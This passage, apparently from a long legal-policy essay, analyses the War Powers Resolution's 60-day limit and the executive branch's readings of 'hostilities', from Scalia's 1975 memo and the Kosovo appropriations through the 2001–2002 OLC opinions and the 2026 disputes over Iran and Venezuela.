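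Scalia admitted that the language of section 2(c) "would clearly prevent" everything Ford had in mind, since Congress had neither declared war nor authorized the operation, and nobody had attacked the United States. But he read 2(c) as a statement of what Congress believed the Constitution to mean. He also cited section 8(d)(1), which disclaims any intent to alter the president's constitutional authority. If the Constitution allowed a president to rescue Americans abroad, then Congress had not taken that power away. Scalia described the power narrowly. It covered getting Americans out, but not making it safe for them to stay, and it probably did not cover evacuating only foreigners.

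A second obstacle was a law that barred spending on the involvement of American forces in hostilities in Vietnam or Cambodia. Scalia thought that troops who merely protected an evacuation would not be involved in hostilities, though he acknowledged "room for argument". At the end of the month, the helicopter evacuation of Saigon met hostile fire and took casualties. Ford relied on his constitutional powers in his report (Reiss Center on Law and Security, *Report 19750430A*). The State Department's legal adviser later conceded that the evacuation had been a section 4(a)(1) situation. That category also covers imminent hostilities, so the concession does not quite contradict Scalia, but his advice had depended on the operation staying limited.

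The 1973 compromise between the House and the Senate supports Scalia on section 2(c). Dudziak (2023), in *The Unhappy Legal History of the War Powers Resolution*, objects that in practice Scalia gave no force to the limit Congress wrote because it differed from the administration's own view of presidential power. Section 8(d)(1) disclaims any change to the constitutional authority of Congress as well as the President's, and it does not settle whose account of either should prevail. Dudziak also complains that the memo stayed secret until a lawsuit settled in 2022, which kept Congress from responding with legislation. This complaint is weaker because the State Department's legal adviser publicly gave a House committee much the same view in 1975.

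Dudziak and Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* quote the legal scholar Oona Hathaway as saying that the memo arguably marks "the beginning of the end" of the resolution. The newsletter adds that it was only the very beginning. That seems right, because Scalia's reading sets aside a rule about when a president may start using force but leaves section 5(b) intact, and an evacuation that is over in a day does not approach that section's 60-day limit.

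### Exchanges of fire

Section 5(b) is triggered by hostilities or imminent hostilities. In 1975 Clement Zablocki, who chaired the House subcommittee reviewing compliance with the resolution, asked the State and Defense Departments how they understood "hostilities", and pointed them to the broad definition in the 1973 House report. They replied on June 5 that the executive branch applied the word to situations in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". They considered hostilities imminent when there was a "serious risk from hostile fire" to the safety of American forces. They said neither term necessarily covered "irregular or infrequent violence", and they thought a definition meant little without an actual set of facts. Harmon endorsed this view in 1980.

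There is a good practical argument for reading the limit narrowly. Congress wrote the resolution to prevent another slide into a war like Vietnam. If one rocket fired at an American base counted as hostilities, any armed group could trigger the 60-day limit, and the president might need a vote in Congress to keep troops there.

The Reagan administration used the definition in August 1981, after US Sixth Fleet aircraft shot down two Libyan jets that had attacked them over the Gulf of Sidra, which the United States regarded as international waters. The administration filed no report because it considered the clash an isolated incident that did not rise to the level of hostilities, and it expected no repetition. This is hard to object to, at least under the 60-day limit, because there was no fighting left to terminate.

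Incidents can accumulate, however, and somebody has to decide when violence is no longer infrequent. Congress made that decision about Lebanon. Reagan had sent Marines there in 1982 in a peacekeeping force. At the end of August 1983, fierce fighting in Beirut killed two of them and injured 14. Savage recounts that Congress passed a law dating the start of the 60-day limit to August 29 and authorizing the mission for another 18 months. Reagan signed it in October but said he did not necessarily agree with the date. He wrote that "isolated or infrequent acts of violence" against American forces did not necessarily amount to hostilities, even when they caused casualties. A few weeks later, a suicide bomber in Lebanon killed 241 American servicemen.

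The simplest reply to Reagan comes from the 1975 letter itself. Later arguments tend to include the phrase about exchanges of fire but omit the second half of the definition, under which a serious risk from hostile fire counts as imminent hostilities. The statute treats imminent and actual hostilities the same way, so that risk starts the 60-day limit even when no one is firing, provided that the president has introduced the force into the situation. By late August the Marines in Beirut were surely at serious risk. The first half of the definition also has a gap, because an "exchange" of fire requires both sides to fire. The Obama administration used that gap in 2011, when it argued that low-risk bombing in Libya was not hostilities.

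### Forces that defend themselves

Section 4(a)(1) applies when American forces "are introduced" into hostilities. Harmon doubted that the reporting rules would cover a case where someone fires on troops who are lawfully in a foreign country and the troops fire back. He thought it fair to read "introduction" as requiring "an active decision to place forces in a hostile situation". The drafting history supports this reading, because the Senate's bill would have required a report whenever American forces were "engaged in hostilities", and Congress chose different words. The argument is respectable for a garrison that returns fire, and Harmon offered it tentatively.

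The Biden administration needed it for a larger conflict with the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. From late 2023 the Houthis attacked merchant ships and American and British warships in the Red Sea. American and British forces began striking targets in Yemen on January 11, 2024, and Biden reported to Congress the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Recent U.S. Airstrikes in the Middle East Under the War Powers Framework* (2024) counts four such reports by February 26, all on joint strikes with Britain. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, also announced regular strikes of its own, sometimes daily, and described them as self-defense. Biden's reports did not mention these strikes. He also did not file a 48-hour report on another joint strike on May 30.

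If the 60-day limit ran from the report of January 12, it expired on March 12, and even the extra 30 days would have ended on April 11. According to iNFOnews' *Middle East conflicts revive clash between the president and Congress over war powers*, the United States had carried out hundreds of strikes since January 11, and the administration was careful to present the campaign as defensive action and not as hostilities under the resolution. A speaker on a Lawfare (2024) podcast had heard a more specific version of this argument in Washington, that "on-the-spot actions" that Central Command or its subordinate commanders authorized to protect their units did not count as hostilities.

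A contributor to Good Authority, a politics site, thought that force against the weapons the Houthis were using on American ships fell well within the president's power to repel attacks. The contributor also warned that earlier presidents had invoked self-defense for the full-scale invasions of Grenada and Panama. If the contributor was right about the Houthis, Biden could lawfully start the strikes, but that does not settle how long he could continue them. Section 5(b) has no exception for force that the president had good reason to use. Section 2(c) lists an attack on the armed forces among the circumstances in which a president may "introduce" forces into hostilities, so its drafters evidently thought that a response to an attack could be an introduction.

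The facts also differed greatly from Harmon's example. The United States sent additional warships to the region after October 7, 2023, and then planned strikes on land. Biden's fourth report, reproduced in Lawfare's *White House Releases Fourth War Powers Resolution Report on Houthi Strikes*, lists underground storage sites and command facilities among the targets. Those were active decisions by any ordinary meaning of the words. Once they had started the 60-day clock, calling the strikes in between self-defense would not have stopped it. At the Brookings session on the Iran war, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, traced the theory to the 1980 opinion and argued that it fitted neither the law nor the facts of the Houthi campaign. His employer, International Crisis Group, had already warned in *Bending the Guardrails* (2024) that any later president could use the administration's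 precedents.

Congress has since required reports on defensive attacks even when the attacks do not trigger the 60-day limit. The requirement gives members information they lacked in 2024. A future administration's lawyers could also cite it as evidence that Congress accepts that some attacks fall outside the limit.

### Kosovo and the power to pay for a war

The Clinton administration did not rely on the meaning of "hostilities" in the 1999 Kosovo conflict. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24 to stop its government's violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Clinton reported to Congress on March 26, so the 60-day limit fell on May 25. The bombing lasted 78 days and ended on June 10, 16 days past the limit.

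Congress had voted on the war repeatedly by then, without settling much. On April 28 the House rejected a declaration of war, rejected a resolution directing Clinton to withdraw, and split 213 to 213 on a measure the Senate had passed in March to authorize the air campaign. It also voted 249 to 180 to block money for ground troops unless Congress specifically authorized them. But both houses then passed an emergency spending law that provided more than $5 billion for the operation and did not mention the War Powers Resolution. Clinton signed it on May 21, four days before the limit.

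The Office of Legal Counsel advised that month that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. Randolph Moss, then head of the office, explained the reasoning in *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo*, which he signed on December 19, 2000. By then the courts had dismissed a suit against Clinton by 31 members of Congress without ruling on the merits.

Section 8(a)(1) appears to forbid inferring approval of a war from a spending law that does not explicitly refer to the resolution. Moss responded that the Constitution lets Congress approve a war without formally declaring it. Congress can do so through a spending law, and the Supreme Court has often accepted appropriations as ratifying executive action. Moss then relied on the rule that one Congress cannot bind a later one. Each new Congress receives its legislative power from the Constitution, and an earlier Congress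 cannot give part of that power away by statute. Otherwise, voters could replace all their representatives and still find the new ones bound by the old ones' policies. The Congress of 1973 therefore could not require the Congress of 1999 to refer explicitly to the resolution for its approval of a war to count.

Moss kept section 8(a)(1) as a "background principle" for interpreting later laws. In his view, if a spending law is ambiguous, the absence of the wording section 8(a)(1) requires counts against authorization. But if Congress clearly intended to authorize the fighting, that intention controls, and the new law repeals section 8(a)(1) to that extent. OLC had taken the same position in 1973, nine days after the resolution became law.

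He had plenty of evidence of what Congress intended. The spending law required a report on the additional forces that the administration planned to send through September 30. Representative David Obey told the House that the money would pay for an 800-plane war with bombing around the clock. Opponents read the bill the same way. Representative Pete Stark warned that it would give Clinton the authorization he needed under the "War Powers Act", and that without it he would have to remove the troops from their mission by May 25. Members who followed the debate would have expected the bombing to continue past that date.

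A critic can accept Moss's point about later Congresses and still reject his conclusion. Congress could have repealed section 8(a)(1) in 1999, or satisfied it by adding a sentence to the bill. It did neither, so the section was still law, and members could have followed it to authorize the war. Three weeks earlier, the House had tied in a vote on whether to do so. According to Lawfare, Congress declined to formally authorize Clinton's use of force but funded it. Judge Paul Friedman, who dismissed the members' suit, wrote in a footnote that the spending law was not an authorization under the resolution. His remark was not binding, and Moss disagreed with it in a footnote of his own.

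Members may also vote for money because they do not want to abandon troops in danger. Judge Raymond Randolph raised this point on appeal, quoting an older decision about Vietnam. Moss answered that the United States had no ground troops fighting in Kosovo and that its pilots were at risk only while flying. If Congress had wanted only to protect them, it could have phased out the money, as it did for Somalia in 1993. That is a fair answer about the troops, but it does not account for members such as Porter Goss, who told the House that "this debate today is not about policy" but about money.

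The 60-day limit was supposed to end a war that Congress had not clearly approved. Under Moss's reading, a president who obtains an emergency spending law before day 62 can argue that he has met the limit, so members who want to fund the forces without endorsing the war have to say so in the bill. At the Brookings session in May 2026, the speakers suggested that Congress do this for Iran by stating in its spending and defense bills that it did not intend to authorize hostilities.

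## The case that Congress cannot set the limit at all

Lawyers who read "hostilities" narrowly, or who find approval for a war in a spending law, can accept that the 60-day limit is valid. Some presidents and officials have instead argued that Congress had no power to enact it. The strong version of this claim is that Congress cannot put a time limit on any operation that the president may lawfully begin. The weaker version, that the limit is invalid only when the country has to defend itself, is much easier to support but tends to expand into the strong one.

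### Nixon's veto

President Nixon wrote in his October 1973 veto message, *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542*, that the resolution would take away, "by a mere legislative act," powers that presidents had properly exercised for almost 200 years. He argued that only a constitutional amendment could do that. His argument assumes that the Constitution gives the president the power to keep fighting for more than 60 days and bars Congress from regulating that power, which is the point in dispute.

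Nixon was particularly disturbed that the limit takes effect when Congress does nothing. He thought Congress should express its will through a full debate and a yes or no vote, for example on funding. The resolution, he said, would instead let every future Congress "handcuff every future President merely by doing nothing and sitting still."

Members of Congress do like to avoid votes on war, so the complaint has some force. But if Congress does nothing, the war must either continue or stop. Without a statute it continues, and the resolution changed that default so that it must stop. The legal scholar John Hart Ely thought this was the purpose, because Congress had been dodging decisions about war since 1950 and did not trust itself to make them unless forced. A related objection is that the limit works as an unconstitutional veto by inaction. Daniel Koffsky, then acting head of OLC, replied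 in *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993) that the president is bound by the 1973 statute, which Congress properly enacted, and not by Congress's later silence. Any law with an expiration date works similarly, since a minority in one house can block its renewal.

Nixon also warned that an adversary might put off serious negotiations until the 60 days were up, hoping American forces would have to leave, and that a president might escalate to finish before the deadline. These are reasonable objections to the policy, but they don't show that Congress lacked the power to adopt it. He was right that vagueness about when the rule applied would lead to "dangerous disagreements" between the branches.

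His historical examples are less persuasive. He wrote that the resolution might have prevented an effective response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the most dangerous part of that crisis lasted 13 days. The scholar Michael Glennon has suggested that the message was drafted to answer the Senate's bill, which restricted when a president could start using force. Congress had mostly adopted the House's approach instead.

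### The opinions of 2001 and 2002

The fullest statement of the weaker claim is the Justice Department's *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* (2001), which John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, wrote for the deputy White House counsel two weeks after the September 11 attacks. Yoo argued that section 2(c), by listing an attack on the United States, recognized the president's constitutional power to respond to one, and that Congress could not put a deadline on that power. Otherwise, he wrote, a president might be unable to respond to an emergency that outlasted the deadline, merely because Congress had not passed a law in time. He conceded in a footnote that the statute's wording covered such cases, but maintained that Congress had exceeded its power.

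The statute does have a gap. It suspends the limit if an attack leaves Congress physically unable to meet, but not if Congress meets and deadlocks. Read literally, it could require a president to stop fighting an enemy that was still attacking American cities. It is hard to believe that the Constitution requires this, and few defenders of the limit would insist on it. But the events of 2001 show how unlikely such a deadlock is. Congress passed an authorization for force on September 14, three days after the attacks, so the president did not need Yoo's argument to continue the war in Afghanistan past day 62.

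By the end of the opinion, Yoo was making a much broader claim, that neither the War Powers Resolution nor the new authorization could "place any limits on the President's determinations as to any terrorist threat," or on the amount, method or timing of the force used in response. He applied this to groups with no demonstrable link to September 11, and he considered the president's decisions unreviewable. If the president alone decides what counts as a threat, and may strike before an attack, an exception for self-defense can cover almost any operation he wants.

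OLC applied similar reasoning to a possible invasion of Iraq in *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (October 23, 2002). It advised that the president could use force to change Iraq's regime if he judged that doing so would remove a threat to American interests, and that "no action by Congress would be necessary." In a footnote, OLC added that Congress could not attach conditions to military funding that interfered with the president's powers as commander in chief. This left Congress able to refuse money but less able to restrict how the president used it. Yoo had written a year earlier that the president's power was subject to congressional appropriations, and Nixon had recommended the funding process as a proper way for Congress to express its will.

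The Office of Legal Counsel, however, was more cautious about the 60-day limit in 2002 than Yoo had been. It wrote that a war based only on the president's own authority would raise "significant constitutional issues" about the limit, but it did not declare the limit void. It also wrote that it had "never formally opined" on the resolution's constitutionality, which is hard to reconcile with its 1980 opinion upholding the limit. It quoted that opinion at length in a footnote while admitting that it had not questioned the resolution consistently. It described section 5(b) as requiring the president to end any "continuous and sustained" use of force within 60 days, a qualification that the statute does not contain.

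Congress also made this argument unnecessary by authorizing force against Iraq. President George W. Bush signed the authorization on October 16, a week before the date of the opinion. In a separate memo of October 21, summarized in the Knight Institute's *The OLC's Opinions*, OLC called the authorization constitutional but unnecessary, and suggested that the president make clear in a signing statement that he did not legally need it.

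In January 2025, Senator Richard Durbin asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to withdraw the two opinions, objecting that they contradicted OLC's own view that a war in the constitutional sense requires Congress's approval. Durbin (2025), in *Withdrawal and Release of Certain OLC Opinions*, wrote that both "remain on the books," although OLC did not appear to have relied on them in its other public memos. On his account, OLC had not repudiated the opinions, so a later administration could still cite them.

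### The claim in 2026

President Trump revived the strong claim on January 8, 2026, after the Senate voted to advance a resolution restricting military action in Venezuela. He wrote on social media that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional and violated Article II, and that all earlier presidents and their Justice Departments had reached the same conclusion. Vice President JD Vance also called the law unconstitutional that day and said the vote would not change the administration's foreign policy.

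The historical part of Trump's claim is wrong. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the 60-day rule an "appropriate reduction" in the president's power, as OLC acknowledged in 2002, and the Justice Department found the limit generally valid in 1980 and 1993. But some earlier administrations did resist the limit. When Ronald Reagan signed the 1983 law on Lebanon, he refused to concede that he would need Congress's authorization once the 60 days expired. In 1990 Secretary of State James Baker told a House committee that the administration considered the 60-day provision unconstitutional.

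Trump's formal letters to Congress about Iran did not rest on the claim that Congress cannot set the limit. When the deadline arrived on May 1, he said it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated," according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). That argument concerns whether the statute's conditions were met, and a president who thought the statute void would not have needed it.

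### Jackson's three categories

The usual starting point for answering the strong claim is a case about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed the steel and that his powers as president and commander in chief were sufficient. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, the one Dellinger applied to Haiti, that has become more influential than the Court's own. He argued that a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done, and described three situations:

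1. When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized an action, the president has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. His authority is at its maximum.
2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, he has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. The outcome is likely to depend on the circumstances.
3. When he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its lowest. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. He wins only if the Constitution bars Congress from acting on it.

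Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other procedures for such cases and Truman had not followed them.

Suppose a president begins an air campaign that Congress has not addressed. On day 10, he is probably in the second category, where a history of similar operations helps him. If he is still bombing on day 63 without authorization, he is in the third, because section 5(b) required him to stop. Showing that earlier presidents bombed other countries without permission is no longer enough. He has to show that Congress, despite its war powers under Article I, has no power to forbid him to continue.

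A president can still win under this framework, because some of his powers are exclusive. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court placed the president in the third category but ruled for him, holding that he alone may recognize foreign governments. Jackson also wrote that he would give the president "the widest latitude" in commanding the armed forces against the outside world. But he was writing about command, and a president can have sole command of the armed forces without the sole right to decide how long the country stays at war.

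An older case, *Little v. Barreme* (1804), is closer to the subject. During the undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress authorized the seizure of certain American ships sailing to French ports. The executive branch ordered the navy to seize ships coming from French ports as well. The Supreme Court held that seizing a ship coming from a French port was unlawful, though Chief Justice John Marshall implied that the president might have had the power to order it if Congress had not legislated. The case supports the idea that a statute can remove a military option the president would otherwise have, but it concerned the capture of a ship rather than an order to end a war.

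### The Justice Department's assessment of 1993

Koffsky relied on *Little v. Barreme* in his 1993 assessment for the National Security Council's legal adviser, which he presented as the Justice Department's current position. He concluded that a court would probably uphold the 60-day limit "on its face," meaning as generally valid, but that the limit would be unconstitutional "as applied" in some circumstances, so a president could disregard it in an exceptional case.

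Koffsky's example of an exception was an evacuation still under way when the extra 30 days ran out. He did not think the president would have to abandon the remaining troops in a combat zone. But he thought 60 days gave a president enough time to conduct "a quite substantial military operation" and make his case to Congress. He wrote that his view would be "much different" if the period were significantly shorter. In 1973 the House had passed a limit of 120 days and the Senate one of 30.

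The State Department's legal adviser had denied that Congress could end the president's independent authority through the mere passage of time, but accepted that it could generally end an operation by cutting off the money. Koffsky thought it would be odd if Congress could stop a war by refusing to pay for it but not by passing a law ordering it to end. He concluded that Congress could generally do either, as long as it did not use funding to direct tactics or leave withdrawing troops in unreasonable danger.

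Koffsky kept to OLC's usual positions on sections 2(c) and 5(c). He also noted that the State Department had recently taken a different view of the 60-day limit and left the government free to make other arguments in court.

One passage helps Nixon's side more than Koffsky seems to have intended. He wrote that Congress could not use a joint resolution to order a withdrawal where the president had implied constitutional authority to act alone. If that authority is as broad as OLC later claimed, this exception could apply to most withdrawals Congress might order. Koffsky avoided this result by reading the authority narrowly. He thought that most operations a president could undertake alone were short and involved few troops, and that no president could commit forces indefinitely. His answer to Nixon was that a president never had the power to wage a long war alone, so the limit usually does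 not reduce his power.

Other defenders of the limit do not need such a narrow view of the president's power. Stephen Carter, a law professor, argued that the power to pass "necessary and proper" laws lets Congress define the extent of its own power to declare war. Louis Henkin, another scholar, distinguished powers that belong to the president alone, which Congress must fund, from powers that Congress may restrict. Under this approach, a president may have authority to start an operation and still have to obey a law that ends it.

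Eugene Rostow defended the president by arguing that the United States has all the powers of a sovereign state under international law, including the power to use force. By Koffsky's account, he assigned to the president the nonjudicial powers that Congress cannot exercise or has not exercised. This argument helps a president when Congress has not legislated, but Congress did legislate in 1973, and Rostow would still have to show that it had no power to do so. The scholars who support the limit have the better argument for most wars of choice, but the weaker claim remains plausible for a continuing attack on the country.

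### Why administrations prefer a narrow reading

An administration that calls the limit void accepts Jackson's third category, the least favorable to the president. It admits that Congress told the president to stop and must then prove that Congress had no power to do so. The bombing can also continue if the administration's lawyers say instead that the operation does not involve hostilities, or that the hostilities are over. They can then argue that Congress has not forbidden anything and that the president is still in the second category.

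Open defiance also makes it harder for judges to avoid the question. In *Crockett v. Reagan*, a 1982 case about military advisers in El Salvador, a federal district court declined to decide whether American forces were in hostilities. But the judge wrote that if Congress ordered a withdrawal and the president disregarded it, there would be "a constitutional impasse appropriate for judicial resolution." Koffsky thought courts might also wait for such a confrontation before ruling on the limit itself. A dispute over how much shooting took place gives courts a reason not to rule. If a president lost on the constitutional question, the ruling would bind later presidents, but the executive branch can replace a weak reading of "hostilities" in the next conflict.

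Defiance would also risk the loss of congressional support that Gray described in his 1990 memo. And military officers are more comfortable following advice that a statute does not cover their operation than advice to violate it.

The claim that Congress cannot set the limit at all can help an administration that never acts on it. Lawyers often choose the reading of a statute that avoids a serious constitutional question, so the more constitutionally doubtful the 60-day limit appears, the easier it is to justify reading it narrowly.

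## The case that the opinions misread the Constitution and the statute

Nearly all executive branch lawyers, including those who accept the 60-day limit, think a president may start a limited conflict without Congress's approval. OLC's critics usually begin by rejecting that view.

### The power to start a war

Rehnquist said that the framers "painted with a broad brush" and left later generations to work out what a president could do alone. *War Powers* (1973), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the Senate's version of the resolution, quotes this remark and replies that the framers were clear about who could start a war. Only one delegate to the Constitutional Convention, Pierce Butler of South Carolina, wanted to give the president that power. The delegates who discussed changing "make war" to "declare war" all worried about giving the president too much power. George Mason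 said he was for "clogging rather than facilitating war". Two years later, Jefferson wrote to Madison that the Constitution had transferred the power to start a war "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay."

The critics can draw support even from Alexander Hamilton, who favored a strong presidency. In 1793, defending Washington's proclamation of neutrality in the war between Britain and France, he argued that the war power was executive by nature and that Congress's power to declare war was an exception. Madison replied that the power was legislative. But Ma points out in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities* that both men thought a president could not wage war without Congress's authorization.

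Defenders of presidential power read the edit at the Convention differently. They argue, according to the national security site The Cipher Brief, that the framers took the power to "make" war away from Congress and left it only the power to give a war its formal legal status. The political scientist James Lebovic, in *The Selling of a Precedent* (2022), answers that the framers never transferred the power to make war to the president, and that the change caused almost no debate. Delegates so wary of executive power would probably have debated a change that gave the president most of the war power.

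The framers' views on conflicts short of war are less clear. According to *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic* (Bradley and Galbraith 2016), most scholars believe that the original Constitution did not let a president start a war. Most also think he needed Congress's approval for most or all smaller uses of nondefensive force, though they disagree more about this. Washington thought he could not undertake an "offensive expedition of importance" against Native American tribes without Congress's approval. A defender of OLC could argue that the words "of importance" suggest Washington had some threshold in mind, but he was hardly thinking of anything as large as the Libya campaign.

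Critics also point to the Constitution's text, which gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque and reprisal as well as to declare war. These letters authorized private shipowners to seize foreign vessels, sometimes when the two countries were not fully at war. If the framers gave Congress control of hostilities that small, it is hard to see why they would have left a bombing campaign to the president. John Hart Ely concluded that Congress had to authorize wars of every size. As Ma summarizes his position, a president needs prior approval for anything beyond a small core of powers, such as repelling attacks and rescuing Americans.

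On this view, OLC's category of war in the constitutional sense has no basis in Article I, which does not mention duration, ground troops or American casualties. Krass called the declaration clause only a "possible constitutionally-based limit" on the president. Her threshold for war depended mainly on the danger to US personnel, but on this reading a country being bombed is at war even if it cannot shoot back.

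The critics leave the president some room to act in an emergency. Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor who testified for the Senate bill, thought the president's power to repel sudden attacks also covered guarding against a threatened attack, as in the Cuban missile crisis. He called this power "a reactive, not a self-starting affirmative power".

### The early cases

The Supreme Court's first war cases arose from the undeclared naval conflict with France. In *Bas v. Tingy*, the justices held that France was an "enemy" under a 1799 statute that set the reward for recapturing an American ship. Justice Samuel Chase wrote that Congress could declare a general war or wage a limited one, "limited in place, in objects, and in time." The critics accept Rehnquist's point that some fighting falls short of full-scale war, but note that Chase placed limited war under Congress's power too. In *Talbot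 v. Seeman* (1801), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the Constitution had vested "the whole powers of war" in Congress, so he looked only to the statutes Congress had passed to determine how far the hostilities extended.

These opinions make it hard to argue that Congress controls only total war. But Congress had authorized the fighting, so neither those opinions nor *Little v. Barreme* settled what President John Adams could have done without authorization.

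Critics also cite the *Prize Cases* of 1863, in which the Court wrote that the president "has no power to initiate or declare a war" against a foreign nation. But the Court was upholding Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, and it held that a president must resist a war that others have begun. Jack Goldsmith, who headed OLC under George W. Bush, makes this point in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* (Executive Functions, 2025). He thinks anyone who relies on the sentence about initiating war has to explain how it fits with the many times presidents have since used force on their own.

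Writing just after Trump bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Goldsmith was confident that the framers would not have thought a president could do this on his own authority, but he doubted that the text forbids it. One plausible reading, he wrote, is that the framers relied mainly on Congress's control of money and the standing military, in which case a president may use any forces Congress has given him without attaching conditions. This reading is probably the best reply to the founding-era evidence, because it explains how the framers could fear presidential wars and still write so little to prevent them. It does not help OLC's test much, because a president with that power would have no reason to ask whether an operation was a war in the constitutional sense.

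### Silence and consent

OLC relies instead on historical practice. In the classic statement of that argument, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in his separate opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case that executive practice could become a "gloss" on the president's power if it was systematic and unbroken, if Congress had long known of it, and if it was "never before questioned". Dudziak's *The Gloss of War* starts from this standard. Unilateral war-making has trouble meeting it because Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in protest against that practice.

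Members of Congress also have reasons to stay silent that have nothing to do with the Constitution. Bradley and Galbraith point out that Congress has to act collectively, while the president can act alone and then interpret his own authority broadly. The public usually rallies behind him once fighting starts. And since *Chadha*, members who object need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to make their objection binding. Both houses voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen in 2019 and to end hostilities against Iran in 2020. Trump vetoed both measures, and neither became law. It would be strange to count the operations that followed such votes as accepted by Congress.

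Executive branch lawyers also choose which history to count, and a list of deployments leaves out the occasions when a president decided he lacked the power to act. Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee collected some of these in 1973. When Colombia asked in 1824 how the United States would resist European intervention in Latin America, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams replied that the ultimate decision belonged to Congress. President James Buchanan told Congress in 1858 that he could not use force without its direct authority except to repel attacks. Engel's figure of 124 unapproved deployments out of 141 would be more informative if someone had also counted the deployments that presidents declined to order.

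The same senators conceded that 19th-century custom gave "a certain informal sanction" to presidents who used force against pirates and slave traders, pursued criminals across borders, or protected Americans where local government had broken down. They distinguished these minor uses from large-scale operations against sovereign states, for which they said no president had claimed unilateral authority before the 20th century. Their threshold has no clearer basis in the text than OLC's. But it depends on whom the United States attacks and why, and it would have required Congress to authorize the Libya campaign.

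### Two precedents on OLC's lists

The Korean War is the largest of OLC's precedents, and Rehnquist called it the "high water mark" of executive action without Congress's express approval. OLC does not claim that a president could fight another war of that size without Congress. According to Dudziak, its lawyers compare smaller conflicts with Korea to make them look modest, and every American conflict since has been smaller except Vietnam.

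When she compared the precedent with archival records and recent scholarship, she found that Truman had ordered the use of force in Korea before the UN Security Council authorized it. In July 1950, the State Department published a legal memo defending him, redacted to obscure that sequence. A close aide's notes indicate that Truman and his advisers did not consider going to Congress in the first crucial days. Truman also thought he was resisting a Soviet plan to expand, but archives opened decades later showed that North Korea had pushed for the invasion and the Soviets had been reluctant.

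Not all of this matters to the law, since a president can misjudge an enemy and still have the power to fight it. The timing of the UN vote is more damaging, because Truman's defenders presented him as carrying out the Security Council's decision. There is also some evidence that Congress acquiesced. The 1973 Senate committee admitted that "scarcely a voice of dissent" arose in Congress when Truman acted, although Dudziak found significant opposition before he committed forces. Just Security's *The Limited War Powers Precedent of the Korean Police Action* argues in reply to her that the war has less force as a legal precedent today than critics fear, because executive branch lawyers themselves accept that the Constitution limits a president's power to start wars.

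A second, smaller example is the Dominican Republic, where President Lyndon Johnson sent troops during a civil war in 1965. In its 1992 opinion on Somalia, OLC cited this intervention as precedent for using the military to protect foreign civilians. Lebovic objects that Johnson's ostensible purpose was to prevent a communist dictatorship, and asks whether the precedent was set by the 1965 operation or by the 1992 one that gave it a new meaning. The humanitarian purpose had some basis, since Johnson first announced the landings as a rescue. But he eventually sent more than 20,000 troops, and OLC drew its rule from the least controversial part of what they did.

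Lebovic also finds the method circular, since OLC's lawyers say the Constitution gives the president a power and then look at what presidents have done to determine what that power is. This criticism goes a little too far, because the way officials have understood an ambiguous text is some evidence of its meaning. The better objection is that the executive branch, which is a party to the dispute, selects and describes the evidence, and nobody has the job of correcting the result. In Balkinization's *When History Becomes Precedent in OLC* (2023), Dudziak contrasts this with litigation, where historians can file briefs challenging an outdated account. She would keep past practice as a guide but require lawyers to revise their account of it as historians learn more, whereas Ely's position gives practice little role outside the president's core powers.

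OLC's lawyers can reply that courts also rely on past practice. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's suspension of private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. The Court also relied heavily on practice in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a case about appointments made while the Senate is in recess, although the president lost. But it has also said that past practice does not by itself create power. The law professor Curtis Bradley, the leading defender of the method, thinks judges have been right to ask for less proof of acquiescence than scholars usually want. He argues that practice now supports limited engagements that a president expects to be short and that do not involve substantial ground troops. Goldsmith doubts that Congress's silence has constitutional significance beyond a few kinds of self-defense,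 and he seriously doubts that it covers the 2025 strikes on Iran.

### What Congress meant by "hostilities"

Even if the critics are wrong about starting wars, they may be right about the 60-day limit, which depends on what Congress meant in 1973. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in its report on the bill that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered the new word "somewhat broader in scope". "Hostilities" included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. "Imminent hostilities" was broader still, and required only a "clear potential" for such a confrontation or for actual armed conflict.

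Two years later, the State and Defense Departments defined hostilities as exchanges of fire, which is arguably narrower than the phrase the drafters had rejected as too narrow. Brian Finucane and Tess Bridgeman object to this in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). They see no good reason to prefer the later views of the executive branch, which tried to veto the law, over the earlier views of the legislature that enacted it. They admit that Congress's position would be much stronger if it had written the committee's explanation into the statute as a definition.

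In the executive's defense, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, told senators in 2011 that "hostilities" was an ambiguous standard and that Congress had "no fixed view" of what it would cover, according to Executive Functions. Some of the 1973 debate supports him. One supporter told the House that the resolution did not try to impose "precise and inflexible definitions" of the war powers, and described its target as a significant number of American forces in combat "for a significant length of time", according to the Congressional Record (1973). The first remark was about the division of power between the branches, so it does little to narrow "hostilities". The second suggests that members had something larger than a skirmish in mind, although the deadline already excludes short operations.

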